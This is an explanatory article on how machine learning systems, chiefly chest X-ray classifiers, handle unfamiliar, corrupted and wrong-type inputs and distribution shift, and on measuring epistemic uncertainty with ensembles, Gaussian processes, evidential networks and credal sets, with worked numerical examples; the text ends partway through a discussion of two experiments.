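# Unfamiliar, corrupted and wrong-type inputs to AI systems in operation

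## What a system assumes about its inputs

Developers build a machine learning system by fitting a mathematical model to example data, then use it on new inputs such as photographs, sensor readings or medical images. This approach depends on the new inputs resembling the training data, and in practice some don't. An unfamiliar input is of the expected kind, but the training data included few or no examples like it. A corrupted input is also of the expected kind, but a sensor, the environment, a transmission fault or a processing step has damaged its content. A wrong-type input has a format, medium or subject that the system was never built to handle.

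Suppose a hospital uses a program to report which lung diseases appear in chest X-rays. It might receive an X-ray from a patient whose disease is so rare that the training data contained no case of it. It might also receive one so badly exposed that the lungs are a grey smear, or a clear X-ray of a knee. The program runs the same arithmetic on all three as on any other image, and returns results that look like any others.

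All three can happen in routine work. *A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection* (Cao, Huang and colleagues, 2020) sorts the inputs that a diagnostic model should reject into similar groups: images unrelated to the task (a wrist film sent to a chest model), incorrectly prepared images, and images of a kind missing from the training data because of selection bias, such as those showing an unseen disease. The knee example comes from *A knee cannot have lung disease* (Wollek, Willem and colleagues, 2022), which points out that hospital staff still label and file images partly by hand. If a patient has had several body parts X-rayed, a mixed-up label is enough to send the knee image to the lung program. If the program also sorts the radiologist's queue by urgency, a confident false finding on the knee can make a patient with a collapsed lung wait longer.

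### Learning from examples

Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce a loss, which measures how far the outputs are from the correct answers. For n training films x₁ … xₙ with correct labels y₁ … yₙ, the algorithm searches for a function f that makes the average (1/n) Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) small. The resulting function gives an output for every input the software can take, including inputs nothing like the n training films.

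Many functions fit the same training films equally well but give different answers on other inputs. The function that training produces depends on the model's architecture and the training procedure, and this built-in preference is usually called inductive bias. It tends to work well on inputs close to the training examples, which is why models can generalise at all. For example, a new film of a common pneumonia resembles the old ones in the features the fitted function depends on. But training never penalised bad answers on inputs far from the examples.

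Developers check that the model generalises by measuring its error on data kept out of training. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) surveys ways to show that a learned component is fit for safety-critical use. It treats this check as a separate verification stage, with its own data set that an independent team can use. The check works like an opinion poll. If the test films come from the same probability distribution p(x, y) as the training films (the training distribution), the share of test films the model gets right estimates the share it will get right on further films from that distribution. If the model gets 90% of 1,000 test films right, the usual 95% margin of error is about two percentage points either way.

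That margin covers only chance variation in which films were drawn for the test. Suppose that 5% of the operational data, meaning the inputs the system receives in real use, comes from another source. Overall accuracy is then 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × a, where a is the accuracy on films from that source, which the test did not measure. If a is zero, the system gets every one of those films wrong, but overall accuracy falls only to 85.5%.

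*Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (2021), a survey of practical methods for AI safety, describes the classical assumption that training and test data come from the same distribution, which implies that the model will run under the conditions it was trained for. For medicine, Cao and colleagues conclude that the validation score indicates where a system has expertise, and that a safe system should withhold a diagnosis outside that area. A test set drawn from the same collection as the training set also has the same quirks. Ashmore and colleagues mention animal photographs in which the background correlates with the species. A model could score well on those by classifying the background, and testing it on photographs from the same collection would not reveal this.

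Even on ordinary inputs, a system can have high accuracy and still miss much of what it is meant to detect. *Real-world testing of an artificial intelligence algorithm* compared a chest X-ray program with a radiologist on 278 images from primary care in Catalonia. The program's average accuracy was 0.95, but its sensitivity, the share of conditions present that it found, was 0.48. Accuracy can be high despite low sensitivity because any given condition is absent from most X-rays, so a program that rarely reports anything is usually right.

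*Machine Learning Robustness* (2024), an introductory text, calls a deployed model robust if its performance stays within a permitted tolerance under a specified range of input changes. Someone has to set both the range and the tolerance, and the tolerance is much stricter for a clinical tool than for a spam filter.

### Confidence, calibration and the errors of a detector

A classifier normally reports a confidence with its answer. It first gives each class a raw score, which can be any real number. The softmax function then turns the scores z₁ … z_K into probabilities by dividing exp(z_k) for each class k by the sum of exp(z_j) over all K classes. The largest probability is the softmax confidence. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%, and so do scores of −8, −9 and −10, because only the differences between scores matter. An input with weak support for every class can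 therefore get the same confidence as an input with strong support for one. The probabilities also add up to 100% over the listed classes even when the right answer is not among them.

A patient can have several diseases at once, so chest X-ray models often score each disease separately, which avoids the last problem. The model that Wollek and colleagues tested passes each disease's score through the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + exp(−z)), and the results need not sum to one. A knee X-ray could therefore score low on every disease. But ordinary training fits the scores only to chest X-rays, so there is no particular reason to expect that it will.

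Calibration is the agreement between a model's confidence and its results. When a well-calibrated model assigns 80% confidence to a set of answers, about 80% of them are correct. Developers measure calibration on a test set, so the result, like measured accuracy, applies only to inputs similar to those in the set. A model that is perfectly calibrated on chest films can still output a 95% probability of pneumonia for an image of a knee.

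Because the model's own confidence is an uncertain guide here, many systems add an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector, which scores each input for unfamiliarity and flags those above a threshold. The detector can miss an unfamiliar input or flag an ordinary one, and the share of ordinary inputs it flags is its false alarm rate. Lowering the threshold catches more unfamiliar inputs but raises the false alarm rate. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of unfamiliar inputs caught against the false alarm rate at every threshold. The area under the curve, called the AUROC or AUC, summarizes the detector's performance as the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

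An AUROC alone isn't enough to predict how many alarms a hospital will get, because it leaves out both the threshold and how rare the odd inputs are. Suppose one film in 1,000 is foreign, and the detector catches 95% of those at a false alarm rate of 5%. Out of 100,000 films, it flags 95 of the 100 foreign ones and 4,995 of the ordinary ones, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are real. This is one reason to set numerical requirements for both misses and false alarms, as Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) recommend in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, instead of asking only for "a robust OOD detector".

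Published figures also need careful reading. Wollek and colleagues trained CheXnet, a widely used chest X-ray model, and got a mean AUC of 83% for recognising each finding in chest X-rays. The same model had an AUC of 50% for separating chest X-rays from other X-rays, because a classifier on its own has no way to reject an input, so it accepted every non-chest X-ray. The study reports this as a false positive rate of 100%, where "positive" means accepted as a chest X-ray. A false positive here is therefore a non-chest X-ray that the model failed to reject, whereas a false alarm would be a chest X-ray wrongly rejected.

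### Where inputs come from

Ashmore and colleagues divide up the possible inputs by their origin. The widest set is the input domain: everything the model can accept, as fixed by the software's input parameters. Their example is a greyscale image of 256 by 256 pixels with 8 bits each. There are 256 to the power 65,536 such images, a number with more than 157,000 digits, and nearly all of them look like television static. Inside that set they mark out three subsets:

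- the operational domain, the inputs to expect when the system works as intended in its intended surroundings;
- the failure domain, the inputs that may arrive when something else in the system has failed;
- the adversarial domain, the inputs that may arrive when somebody is attacking the model.

They illustrate the first two with a camera. A fly on the lens belongs to the operational domain because flies are part of the environment, while a cracked lens belongs to the failure domain because the crack is a state of the system. The two images might look similar, but engineers anticipate them in different ways. They have to study the surroundings and break down the system's requirements to learn what inputs the environment can produce. For inputs caused by faults, they can go through the system's design part by part and ask what each failure would do to the image. The design may also stop a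 bad image before it reaches the model, for instance by ignoring a camera that has failed its built-in test.

Both exercises are hard to finish. The operational domain is usually a thin, irregular region of an enormous input space, and Ashmore and colleagues list measuring how completely a data set covers it as an open problem. Collecting examples of failures is often expensive or dangerous, so developers have to manufacture them, and checking that these resemble real failures is also an open problem. One modest technique is to search the data for large empty regions. If an input falls well inside one, the system should at least detect that it has no training data from there.

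The knee film is within the input domain because, once software has scaled it to the right size, it is a greyscale grid that the model can process without an error. A file in a format that the software cannot open is outside that domain, but it is much easier to handle because the program fails visibly.

### The design domain and what the model covers

Engineers call the conditions under which a system is meant to work its operational design domain (ODD). A car's ODD might list road types, countries, speeds and weather. Hodge and colleagues build the ODD from descriptions of the environment and the system, and safety claims hold only inside it.

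Such limits can be specific. For example, the makers of one commercial chest X-ray tool developed it for frontal films of adults, according to *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis*, a study that tested the tool on children. The tool was trained on 262,445 adult films from many regions and various manufacturers' machines, and it gives a score from 0 to 100 for each of ten findings. A child's film is outside those limits, however many adult films were used in training. A frontal film of an adult with a disease outside the ten findings meets the limits on patient and projection, but the tool has no score for that disease.

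Hodge and colleagues represent the relation between the ODD and the model as nested regions. The outermost region, W, is the world, meaning all the data the system could encounter. Within it is the ODD, C. The model covers a region M that approximates C imperfectly, and part of C lies outside M because the data there was too thin or faulty. Inside M are holes, B, where the model gives wrong answers because of its structure or its training.

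Their example is a traffic-sign detector for a car built for the European market. A Chinese sign is outside the operational design domain (ODD). A rare European sign that appears in only a few training images is inside the ODD, but the model may not have learned it, so it falls in the uncovered margin. Holes are less obvious. They can arise when developers choose the training settings that give the best overall score and the resulting model happens not to have learned a particular sign.

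The three failures call for different repairs. The Chinese sign requires either keeping the car out of China or widening the ODD and starting again. The rare sign requires more training pictures. The hole requires a change to the model or its training. It can also be hard to detect, because signs of that sort may have been well represented in the training data, in which case a detector that compares new inputs with that data would not flag them.

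The diagram also shows why the phrase "out of distribution" is incomplete without saying which distribution. The rare sign is outside the distribution the model covers but within the ODD. Hodge and colleagues also count the holes as out of distribution, which stretches the phrase to cover errors on fairly ordinary inputs.

### Kinds of distribution shift

The departures described so far concern single inputs. Distribution shift concerns the data as a whole, and is any difference between the distribution of the operational data and the training distribution. If x is the input and y is the correct label, the joint distribution factors in two ways, p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y), and the standard kinds of shift differ in which factor changes.

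| Kind | What changes | What stays the same | Chest X-ray example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | p(x), how often each sort of input occurs | p(y\|x), the label probabilities for a given input | The hospital treats more elderly patients |
| Label shift | p(y), how common each label is | p(x\|y), how each disease looks | Pneumonia becomes more common in winter |
| Concept shift | p(y\|x), the label probabilities for a given input | p(x) | Doctors redefine a diagnosis |

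Covariate shift can cause errors even though the right answer for any given film hasn't changed, because the model only approximates p(y|x), and does so best where it had the most training data. In Hodge and colleagues' illustration, the true boundary between two classes stays fixed while the data drifts towards it, into the region where small errors in the learned boundary matter most. Their standard example is a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night.

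Label shift can do damage without a single strange-looking film. Suppose a program catches 90% of pneumonias and wrongly reports pneumonia in 10% of other films. Where 10% of patients have the disease, half of its positive reports are correct. Where 1% have it, about 8% are. Each disease looks the same as before, yet a positive report now means something quite different. (Strictly, p(x) and p(y|x) change here too, as a consequence. What defines label shift is that p(x|y) stays fixed.)

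Real causes of shift don't always fit the table's categories. Hodge and colleagues list several causes of covariate shift: blurred cameras, heavier rain than anyone planned for, sampling bias, an American car imported to Britain, and a software module that works in Celsius inside a system that expects Fahrenheit. The last fits the definition badly, because a reading of 30 used to mean frost and now means a hot day. For a model that predicts ice on the road, p(y|x) has changed. Severe blur may also change p(y|x). If it erases a small nodule, the film may look just like a healthy one, and that appearance no longer goes with the same label.

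The term "semantic shift" has different meanings in different papers. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) treats it as another name for label shift and applies it to the arrival of new classes. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) also uses it for new classes but treats label shift as a separate kind. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) defines it as a change in p(y), and *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) defines it as a change in the relationship between input and target. Hodge and colleagues use it to cover both label shift and concept shift. A winter rise in pneumonia is a label shift, so it is a semantic shift under Hodge and colleagues' definition but not under that of *Beyond Binary*.

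New classes fit the formula for label shift poorly, because it requires p(x|y) to stay the same, and a disease with no training examples had no p(x|y) in the first place. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (2021) avoids this problem by using label shift only for changed class proportions and treating inputs from outside the known classes separately. People who monitor working systems use different terms again. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) use "data drift" for covariate shift and "label drift" for a change in the model's own predictions. Engineers can track those predictions immediately, whereas the correct labels may arrive months later or never.

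### How the three departures overlap

The rare-disease film lies within both the operational domain and the operational design domain (ODD), but outside what the model covers. The model will probably report wrongly that the film shows no disease. In *CheXseen*, Shi, Malhi and colleagues (2021) trained chest X-ray models on some diseases, tested them on others, and found that the models tended to label the unseen diseases "no disease".

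The badly exposed film is harder to classify. It belongs to the failure domain if the X-ray machine has a fault, but it is part of normal operation if the patient moved or the settings didn't suit the patient's build. Whether it falls outside the ODD depends on whether the ODD specifies exposure limits. The knee X-ray is clearly outside the ODD, and it reaches the system because of a clerical failure elsewhere.

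One film can have more than one of these problems, as when a patient with a rare disease gets a bad exposure. Heavy damage also makes a film unfamiliar, while mild damage of a kind found in the training data does not. A wrong-type input can also be familiar. Wollek and colleagues deliberately included non-chest images in training, after which a knee film resembled some of the training data but was still the wrong subject for a lung program. Whether an input is unfamiliar depends on what examples the model had, whether it is corrupted depends on what happened to the signal, and whether it is the wrong type depends on what the system is for.

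Authors classify borderline cases differently. Cao and colleagues class side views and children's X-rays as incorrectly prepared, together with blurred images and wrong file formats. For the makers of a tool for adult, frontal-view X-rays, a child's X-ray is outside the intended use, even if the radiographer did everything right. Naveed and colleagues group novel inputs, noise, drifted data and malicious inputs under "out-of-distribution". This grouping is convenient for a monitoring team but too broad for working out what went wrong.

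These inputs can occur without an attacker, as when a patient has a rare disease, an exposure goes wrong or staff mix up labels. Naveed and colleagues trace incorrect formats, missing values and corrupted data to a lack of constraints on inputs and to bugs in the software that carries data to the model. An attacker can produce the same inputs on purpose, and *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* classifies adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to cause an error, as covariate shift. But an attacker searches for the input that does the most harm, so good results on accidental damage are little evidence of resistance to attack.

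### "AI corruption" in the National Academies' sense

The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter of a report on testing AI for the US Department of the Air Force, uses the word "corruption" much more broadly. The report's committee found no standard definition and wrote one. It defines AI corruption as any "deliberate or unintentional manipulation" of an AI system's data, machinery or code that makes the results missing, inaccurate or misleading, that denies or degrades use of the system, or that forces the system to expose hidden information from its training or configuration.

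Corrupted inputs are only a narrow part of what the committee's definition covers. The definition includes both attacks and accidents, with examples ranging from breaking into a server to heavy rain or fog distorting a sensor. It also covers the training data, the machine and the code, so tampering with the model counts even when every input is clean. Leaks of secret training data count too, although the system's ordinary answers may still be accurate during a leak. This breadth suits an air force, which has to plan for both an enemy and bad weather in the same test programme.

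But the definition is narrower in one respect, because it depends on the effect on the system. A slightly blurred film that the program still reads correctly is a corrupted input, but it is not a case of AI corruption under the committee's definition. Neither is the rare-disease film, since no one and nothing has manipulated it. The National Academies discuss that sort of case separately, among the general risks of AI in operation, and give the example of a model with no training data from below-freezing weather.

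## Epistemic uncertainty and how it is measured

A chest X-ray program might output a 50% probability of pneumonia for two different reasons. The film may show a faint shadow of a kind that appeared in thousands of training films, and half of those patients had pneumonia. Or the patient may be of a kind that the training data hardly included, in which case the 50% is close to a guess. More training films would improve the estimate for the unusual patient, but not for the one with the shadow.

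The uncertainty about the shadow is aleatoric, from the Latin for dice, and the uncertainty about the unusual patient is epistemic, from the Greek for knowledge. In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, a paper on risk in engineering, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it by gathering more data or refining the model, and aleatory (their word for aleatoric) if not.

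In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from inherently random effects, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from ignorance of the best model. They compare tossing a coin with guessing whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili is as unsure about the word as about the coin, but a dictionary can remove only the uncertainty about the word.

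Epistemic uncertainty can be divided into model uncertainty and approximation uncertainty. Training searches a fixed family of functions, such as all the settings of a particular network. Model uncertainty is doubt about whether that family contains the right function. Approximation uncertainty is doubt about whether training found the best function in the family, and it shrinks with more data. Most practical methods measure only approximation uncertainty, because they assume the family contains the right function.

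### Where the line falls

Whether uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic depends partly on which inputs a model receives. Suppose that two lung diseases look so alike on frontal X-rays that no number of these images could distinguish them. For a program that receives only frontal X-rays, the uncertainty is aleatoric. If the hospital adds a side view on which the diseases differ, the same uncertainty becomes reducible. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate this with two classes that overlap when plotted on one measurement and separate completely when plotted on two. However, a model with more inputs needs more data to fit, so adding the measurement raises epistemic uncertainty as it lowers aleatoric uncertainty.

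The split between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty also depends on the choice of model. *The Role of Epistemic Uncertainty Estimations in Seismic Safety Decision Making* attributes aleatory variability in earthquake hazard analysis to the earthquake effects that the model leaves out. A heavily simplified model therefore has more aleatory variability and less epistemic uncertainty than a detailed model of the same ground, so low epistemic uncertainty can be a sign that a model is crude.

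Some randomness may be irreducible under any model. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, point out that a die roll is random only for a model that ignores the details of the throw, whereas standard quantum mechanics treats radioactive decay as random by physical law. The aleatoric uncertainty of a chest X-ray program is nearly always like that of the die roll. It is the uncertainty that remains given the kind of image and the family of functions the program uses, and a better scanner might remove some of it.

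The two kinds of uncertainty also mix within a single estimate. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026) observe in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* that they often coexist and interact in engineering. For example, engineers estimating the wind load on a building treat the wind as random but learn its statistics from a limited record. Li and colleagues conclude that the model of the random part is itself epistemic, since more records would improve it. Similarly, if a classifier assigns 50% to the faint shadow after seeing only five similar films, nobody should be confident that the true proportion is a half.

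### Splitting the entropy

A single averaged probability can't show whether uncertainty comes from chance or from lack of knowledge. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate this with a coin. One observer knows that the coin is fair, and another considers every probability of heads from 0 to 1 equally likely. Averaging over the possibilities gives both observers a probability of one half for heads, although only the second is unsure of the coin's bias. To measure epistemic uncertainty, developers therefore have to look at how the candidate models' predictions vary, not just at their average.

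The usual way to measure a classifier's epistemic uncertainty is to split the entropy of its prediction. The entropy of a prediction p is H(p) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y), summed over the possible answers y. It is zero when one answer has probability 1. With two possible answers, its maximum is 1 bit, when each has probability 0.5.

Take an ensemble, meaning several models trained for the same task. Let it have M members, and let pᵢ(y) be the probability that member i gives to answer y for a particular input. The ensemble's prediction is the average p̄(y) = (1/M) Σᵢ pᵢ(y), and the total uncertainty is the entropy of that average:

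H(p̄) = −Σ p̄(y) log₂ p̄(y)

Replacing the p̄(y) in front of the logarithm with the average it stands for gives

H(p̄) = −(1/M) Σᵢ Σ pᵢ(y) log₂ p̄(y)

where the inner sum runs over the answers. Now log₂ p̄(y) equals log₂ pᵢ(y) − log₂[pᵢ(y)/p̄(y)], and substituting this gives

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σᵢ H(pᵢ) + (1/M) Σᵢ Σ pᵢ(y) log₂[pᵢ(y)/p̄(y)]

The first term on the right is the average entropy of the members' own predictions, which serves as the aleatoric part. The second term, the epistemic part, is the average distance of the members' predictions from the ensemble's, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is never negative, and it is zero only if all members make the same prediction. It also equals the mutual information between the answer and the member. If someone drew a member at random and then drew an answer from its prediction, this is the average number of bits of information the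 answer would give about which member was drawn.

Three ensembles that classify films as pneumonia or no pneumonia show how the split behaves.

| Probability of pneumonia from each member | Average | Total entropy (bits) | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All give 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Half give 0.95, half give 0.05 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| All give 0.99, on an unfamiliar film | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

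The ensemble whose members all give 0.5 and the one divided between 0.95 and 0.05 have the same average and total entropy. A user who saw only the average could not tell them apart, but separating out the epistemic part of the entropy distinguishes them. The ensemble whose members all give 0.99 has an epistemic part of zero, as it would on a textbook case of pneumonia. The formula uses only the members' outputs, not the training data, so it can detect unfamiliarity only if unfamiliarity makes the outputs differ.

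The split can also give a lower epistemic score to a state of greater ignorance. A very large ensemble whose outputs spread evenly from 0 to 1 represents the observer who knows nothing about the coin. Its total entropy is 1 bit and its average member entropy is 1/(2 ln 2), or about 0.72, which leaves an epistemic part of only 0.28. The ensemble divided between 0.95 and 0.05 scores 0.71, although its members have narrowed the probability down to two values. Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that variance has a similar flaw, since the even spread doesn't maximise it either.

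For models that predict a number instead of a class, the corresponding split uses variance. Each member outputs a mean and a variance. The average of the members' variances is the aleatoric part, and the variance of their means is the epistemic part. If one member predicts a mean of 3 and another predicts a mean of 7, each with a variance of 1, the aleatoric part is 1, the epistemic part is 4 and the total is 5.

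### How five methods produce an estimate

In Bayesian statistics, the members would come from the posterior distribution. The modeller starts with a prior, which gives every candidate function a weight, and multiplies each weight by how well that function predicted the training data. For a network with millions of parameters, nobody can compute the result exactly, so most methods use an approximation that takes less computation.

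To build a **deep ensemble**, the developer trains several networks, usually five to ten, with the same architecture on the same data. Each starts from different random weights and receives the training examples in a different random order, so each learns a slightly different function. Every network then processes each new input, and the developer computes the split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty from their outputs. If the task is to predict a number y, each network outputs a mean μ and a variance σ², and training minimises ½ log σ² + (y − μ)²/(2σ²). A larger σ² shrinks the error term but increases the logarithm, so the network learns to output a large variance only where its errors tend to be large. Anteneh (2026), in *Quantum parameter estimation with uncertainty quantification from continuous measurement data*, warns that networks trained on squared error alone form highly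 overconfident ensembles. The method assumes that varying the starting weights and example order produces about the same range of functions as the data allow.

**Monte Carlo dropout.** Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of a network's units at each step. Developers normally turn it off once training ends. In Monte Carlo dropout they leave it on, pass the same input through the network perhaps 50 times with different units switched off, and treat the 50 outputs as an ensemble. This needs only one trained network. Hüllermeier and Waegeman present it as a form of approximate Bayesian inference, and its quality depends on how well randomly thinned copies of one network represent the posterior. The copies share all their weights, so they may resemble one another more than separately trained networks would. If the developer fixes the dropout rate in advance, the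 procedure does not guarantee that the spread of the outputs shrinks as the training set grows.

**Gaussian processes.** This method puts a probability distribution directly on functions. The modeller chooses a kernel k(x, x′), which states how strongly the function's values at two inputs should correlate, typically k = exp(−d²/2ℓ²) for inputs a distance d apart. The length-scale ℓ sets how quickly the correlation fades. For regression with noise of variance σ², the epistemic variance at a new input x is

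k(x, x) − K(x, X) [K(X, X) + σ²I]⁻¹ K(X, x)

where X stands for the training inputs, each K holds the kernel's values for the pairs of inputs named, and I is the identity matrix. With one training input and noise variance 0.1, this reduces to 1 − k²/1.1. It equals 0.09 at the training input itself, 0.67 at a distance of one length-scale and almost exactly 1 at three.

This method therefore guarantees that the estimate rises with distance from the data, which none of the neural-network methods does. But the modeller has to choose a suitable measure of distance. If ℓ were ten times longer, the input that scored 0.67 would score 0.10. For images, the difference between pixel values is a poor measure, because shifting a film sideways by a centimetre changes many pixels without changing anything medically relevant.

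An **evidential network** outputs an amount of evidence eₖ ≥ 0 for each of K classes. Adding 1 to each gives αₖ = eₖ + 1, and these numbers define a Dirichlet distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. With S as the sum of the αₖ, the predicted probability of class k is αₖ/S and the uncertainty is K/S. For two classes and no evidence, the prediction is 50% with uncertainty 1. With 49 units of evidence for each class, the prediction is still 50%, but the uncertainty drops to 0.02. This distinguishes the two observers of the coin with one pass through one network. The method assumes that the network will output little evidence for inputs it did not train on, which may not hold because the evidence is itself the output of a fitted function.

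A **credal set** is a set of probability distributions that the modeller uses in place of a single one. The modeller starts with many priors and updates each on the data, which yields a range of answers. In a common version for counts, if a coin has landed heads n times in N tosses, its probability of heads lies between n/(N + s) and (n + s)/(N + s), where the modeller chooses s. The width of this interval measures the modeller's ignorance. With s = 2, the interval runs from 0 to 1 before any toss, from 0.42 to 0.58 after 5 heads in 10 tosses, and from 0.499 to 0.501 after 500 heads in 1,000. Hüllermeier and Waegeman say that sets are arguably better than single distributions at expressing a lack of knowledge, but caution that the computations can become demanding.

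Manchingal, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models*, argue for set-based methods. They report that these methods detected unfamiliar images better than deep ensembles and Bayesian networks did on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. They develop such methods themselves, so an independent comparison would be stronger evidence. The advantage also depends on how the set is constructed. If a developer uses the range of an ensemble's outputs, the interval has zero width whenever the members agree, whether the image shows a knee or a lung.

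### The argument from disagreement

The case for using ensembles to detect unfamiliar inputs goes roughly like this:

1. Models that fit the training data about equally well will give different answers on unfamiliar inputs, because the data don't constrain them there.
2. An ensemble is a sample of such models.
3. So when the members of an ensemble disagree about an input, it is probably unfamiliar, and when they agree, it is probably not.

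Each step has problems.

Whether plausible models disagree on an unfamiliar input depends on which models the developer allows. Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe an example in which a class is known to occupy a rectangle, and the learner keeps every rectangle consistent with its data. If the sides must be parallel to the axes, all the remaining rectangles agree about two of three new points. If tilted rectangles are also allowed, the remaining rectangles disagree about all three points, even though the data and the points are the same.

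Even in a suitable family of models, the members may extrapolate similarly. Suppose that two classifiers turn an input x into a probability with the sigmoid function, one applying it to x and the other to 1.2x, and that the training data lie between −1 and 1. At x = 1 their outputs are 0.73 and 0.77. At x = 10, far outside the data, both exceed 0.9999. The outputs are closer together at the less familiar input, so the epistemic part of the entropy is smaller there. Neural networks are more flexible, and the members of an ensemble may predict different classes far from the data and so disagree strongly, but ordinary training does not require them to.

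Shi and colleagues found that chest X-ray models tend to label unseen diseases "no disease", which is a realistic example of an error that ensemble members could share. If every member learns this tendency from the same films, they will all give the same wrong answer.

Disagreement among ensemble members also does not reveal concept shift. If doctors redefine a diagnosis, the members still agree as much as before. Hüllermeier and Waegeman make the same point using a coin. Many tosses give a good estimate of its bias and a margin of error, but both become worthless if someone may swap the coin between tosses.

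**Does an ensemble sample the plausible models?** Haußmann and colleagues separate four sources of epistemic uncertainty:

- training variability, the differences between training runs on the same data;
- data variability, the differences that another training set of the same size would have made;
- model bias, the gap between the truth and the best function in the chosen family;
- domain shift, the gap between the conditions of training and those of use.

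A standard deep ensemble varies only the starting weights and the order of the examples, so the spread of its predictions directly reflects only training variability. The other three sources affect all members together. The prediction of member i can be written as the truth plus b plus eᵢ, where b is an error that all members share and eᵢ is the member's own error. Subtracting the ensemble's average from a member's prediction cancels b, so the variance reflects only the eᵢ, however large b is.

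Adding members to an ensemble doesn't reveal the error they all share. If the variance between training runs is v, an ensemble of M members has an expected variance of v(1 − 1/M) when the sum of squares is divided by M. Five members give 80% of v, ten give 90% and a thousand give 99.9%. A very large ensemble therefore only measures more precisely how much training runs differ. The computation needed for training and running also grows in proportion to M, as Manchingal and colleagues point out.

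Developers could try to make an ensemble more varied by training each member on a different random selection of the data. This would add data variability, but Anteneh notes that it worsens the performance of deep networks. He suggests mixing architectures, which might capture more of the epistemic uncertainty. The members would still share any gaps and quirks in the training data.

Evidential networks avoid the sampling problem by not sampling, but their training labels create another. A network can learn from labelled films how often each disease occurs among films that look alike, but not how much evidence there was. The amount of evidence it reports therefore depends heavily on the loss function. Manchingal and colleagues cite findings that with many of these loss functions, epistemic uncertainty doesn't fall as data accumulate, though by definition it should. Some versions also need unfamiliar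 examples during training, and a developer may not have any that resemble those encountered in use.

Disagreement among ensemble members does not necessarily mean that an input is unfamiliar. Members can also disagree about familiar inputs, such as films near the boundary between two classes, or because training was unstable. A more general objection concerns what the mutual information measures. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* that researchers use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for too many different things. Some use "epistemic" to mean uncertainty about a model's parameters, others the mutual information, and others how much the entropy of the prediction would fall if the model received unlimited new data. These quantities can coincide in special cases but generally differ.

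Reducible uncertainty, taken literally, is the entropy of the current prediction minus the entropy of the prediction after infinite data. The mutual information is only an estimate of this quantity, and the coin of unknown bias shows how far off it can be. Before any toss, the total entropy is 1 bit and the mutual information is 0.28 bits. If the coin has two heads, endless tossing will reduce the entropy to zero, so the whole bit was reducible. If the coin is fair, the entropy will stay at 1 bit, so none of it was. The mutual information is the average reducible amount over all the coins that the observer considers possible.

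Bickford Smith and colleagues tested this on models that were simple enough for exact calculation and certain to reach the truth given enough data. They compared the estimate with the actual reduction after 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 observations, averaging over 50 random runs. Errors were large when data were scarce, which is when one would want to rely on the estimate, and shrank as data accumulated.

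Mutual information is still useful. Developers also use it to choose which new examples to label, and Bickford Smith and colleagues find that it works better for this than total entropy. They attribute this to the fact that it tracks how much the next observation will reveal about the parameters, which suits the short horizon of that task. Detecting an unfamiliar film is a different task, so the finding may not apply there.

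Their own proposal starts from a decision and the losses attached to it. It defines uncertainty as the lowest expected loss, according to the model, that any action can achieve. If the task is to give a number and the loss is the squared error, this equals the variance. If the task is to give a probability and the loss is logarithmic, it equals the entropy. The reducible part is how much this expected loss would fall if new data were collected in a specified way. The way of collecting data matters for the X-ray program because another 10,000 films from the same hospital and the same kinds of patients would not reduce uncertainty about a disease that the hospital never sees.

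On this view, uncertainty is a property of the model's own probabilities, which may be wrong, so Bickford Smith and colleagues insist on checking a model against outside data before trusting it. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) objects to keeping this check separate and builds it into the measure as a bias term, which corresponds to the shared error b. Estimating this term requires correct answers, which a system in use rarely has when it needs a warning.

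### Two experiments with shifted data

These objections show that disagreement within an ensemble can fail to measure epistemic uncertainty, but experiments are needed to find out how often it fails. In two recent experiments, the variance of an ensemble rose when the data shifted.

De Lucas Alvarez, Laux and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution and Uncertainty Behavior of Learned Residual Gyro Correction for Gyro-Stellar Estimation*, trained a network to predict the error of a satellite's gyroscope from one second of readings. The gyroscope measures the satellite's rotation, but its readings drift over time. The satellite checks its orientation with star trackers, which are cameras that recognise stars. The team had 100 simulated logs of about 3.24 hours each and used 40% for training. Under normal conditions, the correction cut the mean error from 0.0066 to 0.0006 degrees per second.

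They then formed an ensemble of five such networks from different random starts and simulated degraded sensors at three levels of severity. The degradation included correlated noise, vibration, extra drift, and star-tracker readings that froze for 2, 5 or 15 seconds depending on the level. The variance between the networks rose with each level, and the distributions for the three levels overlapped very little. The aleatoric variance that the networks predicted also rose, but its distributions overlapped more and its calibration was inconsistent.

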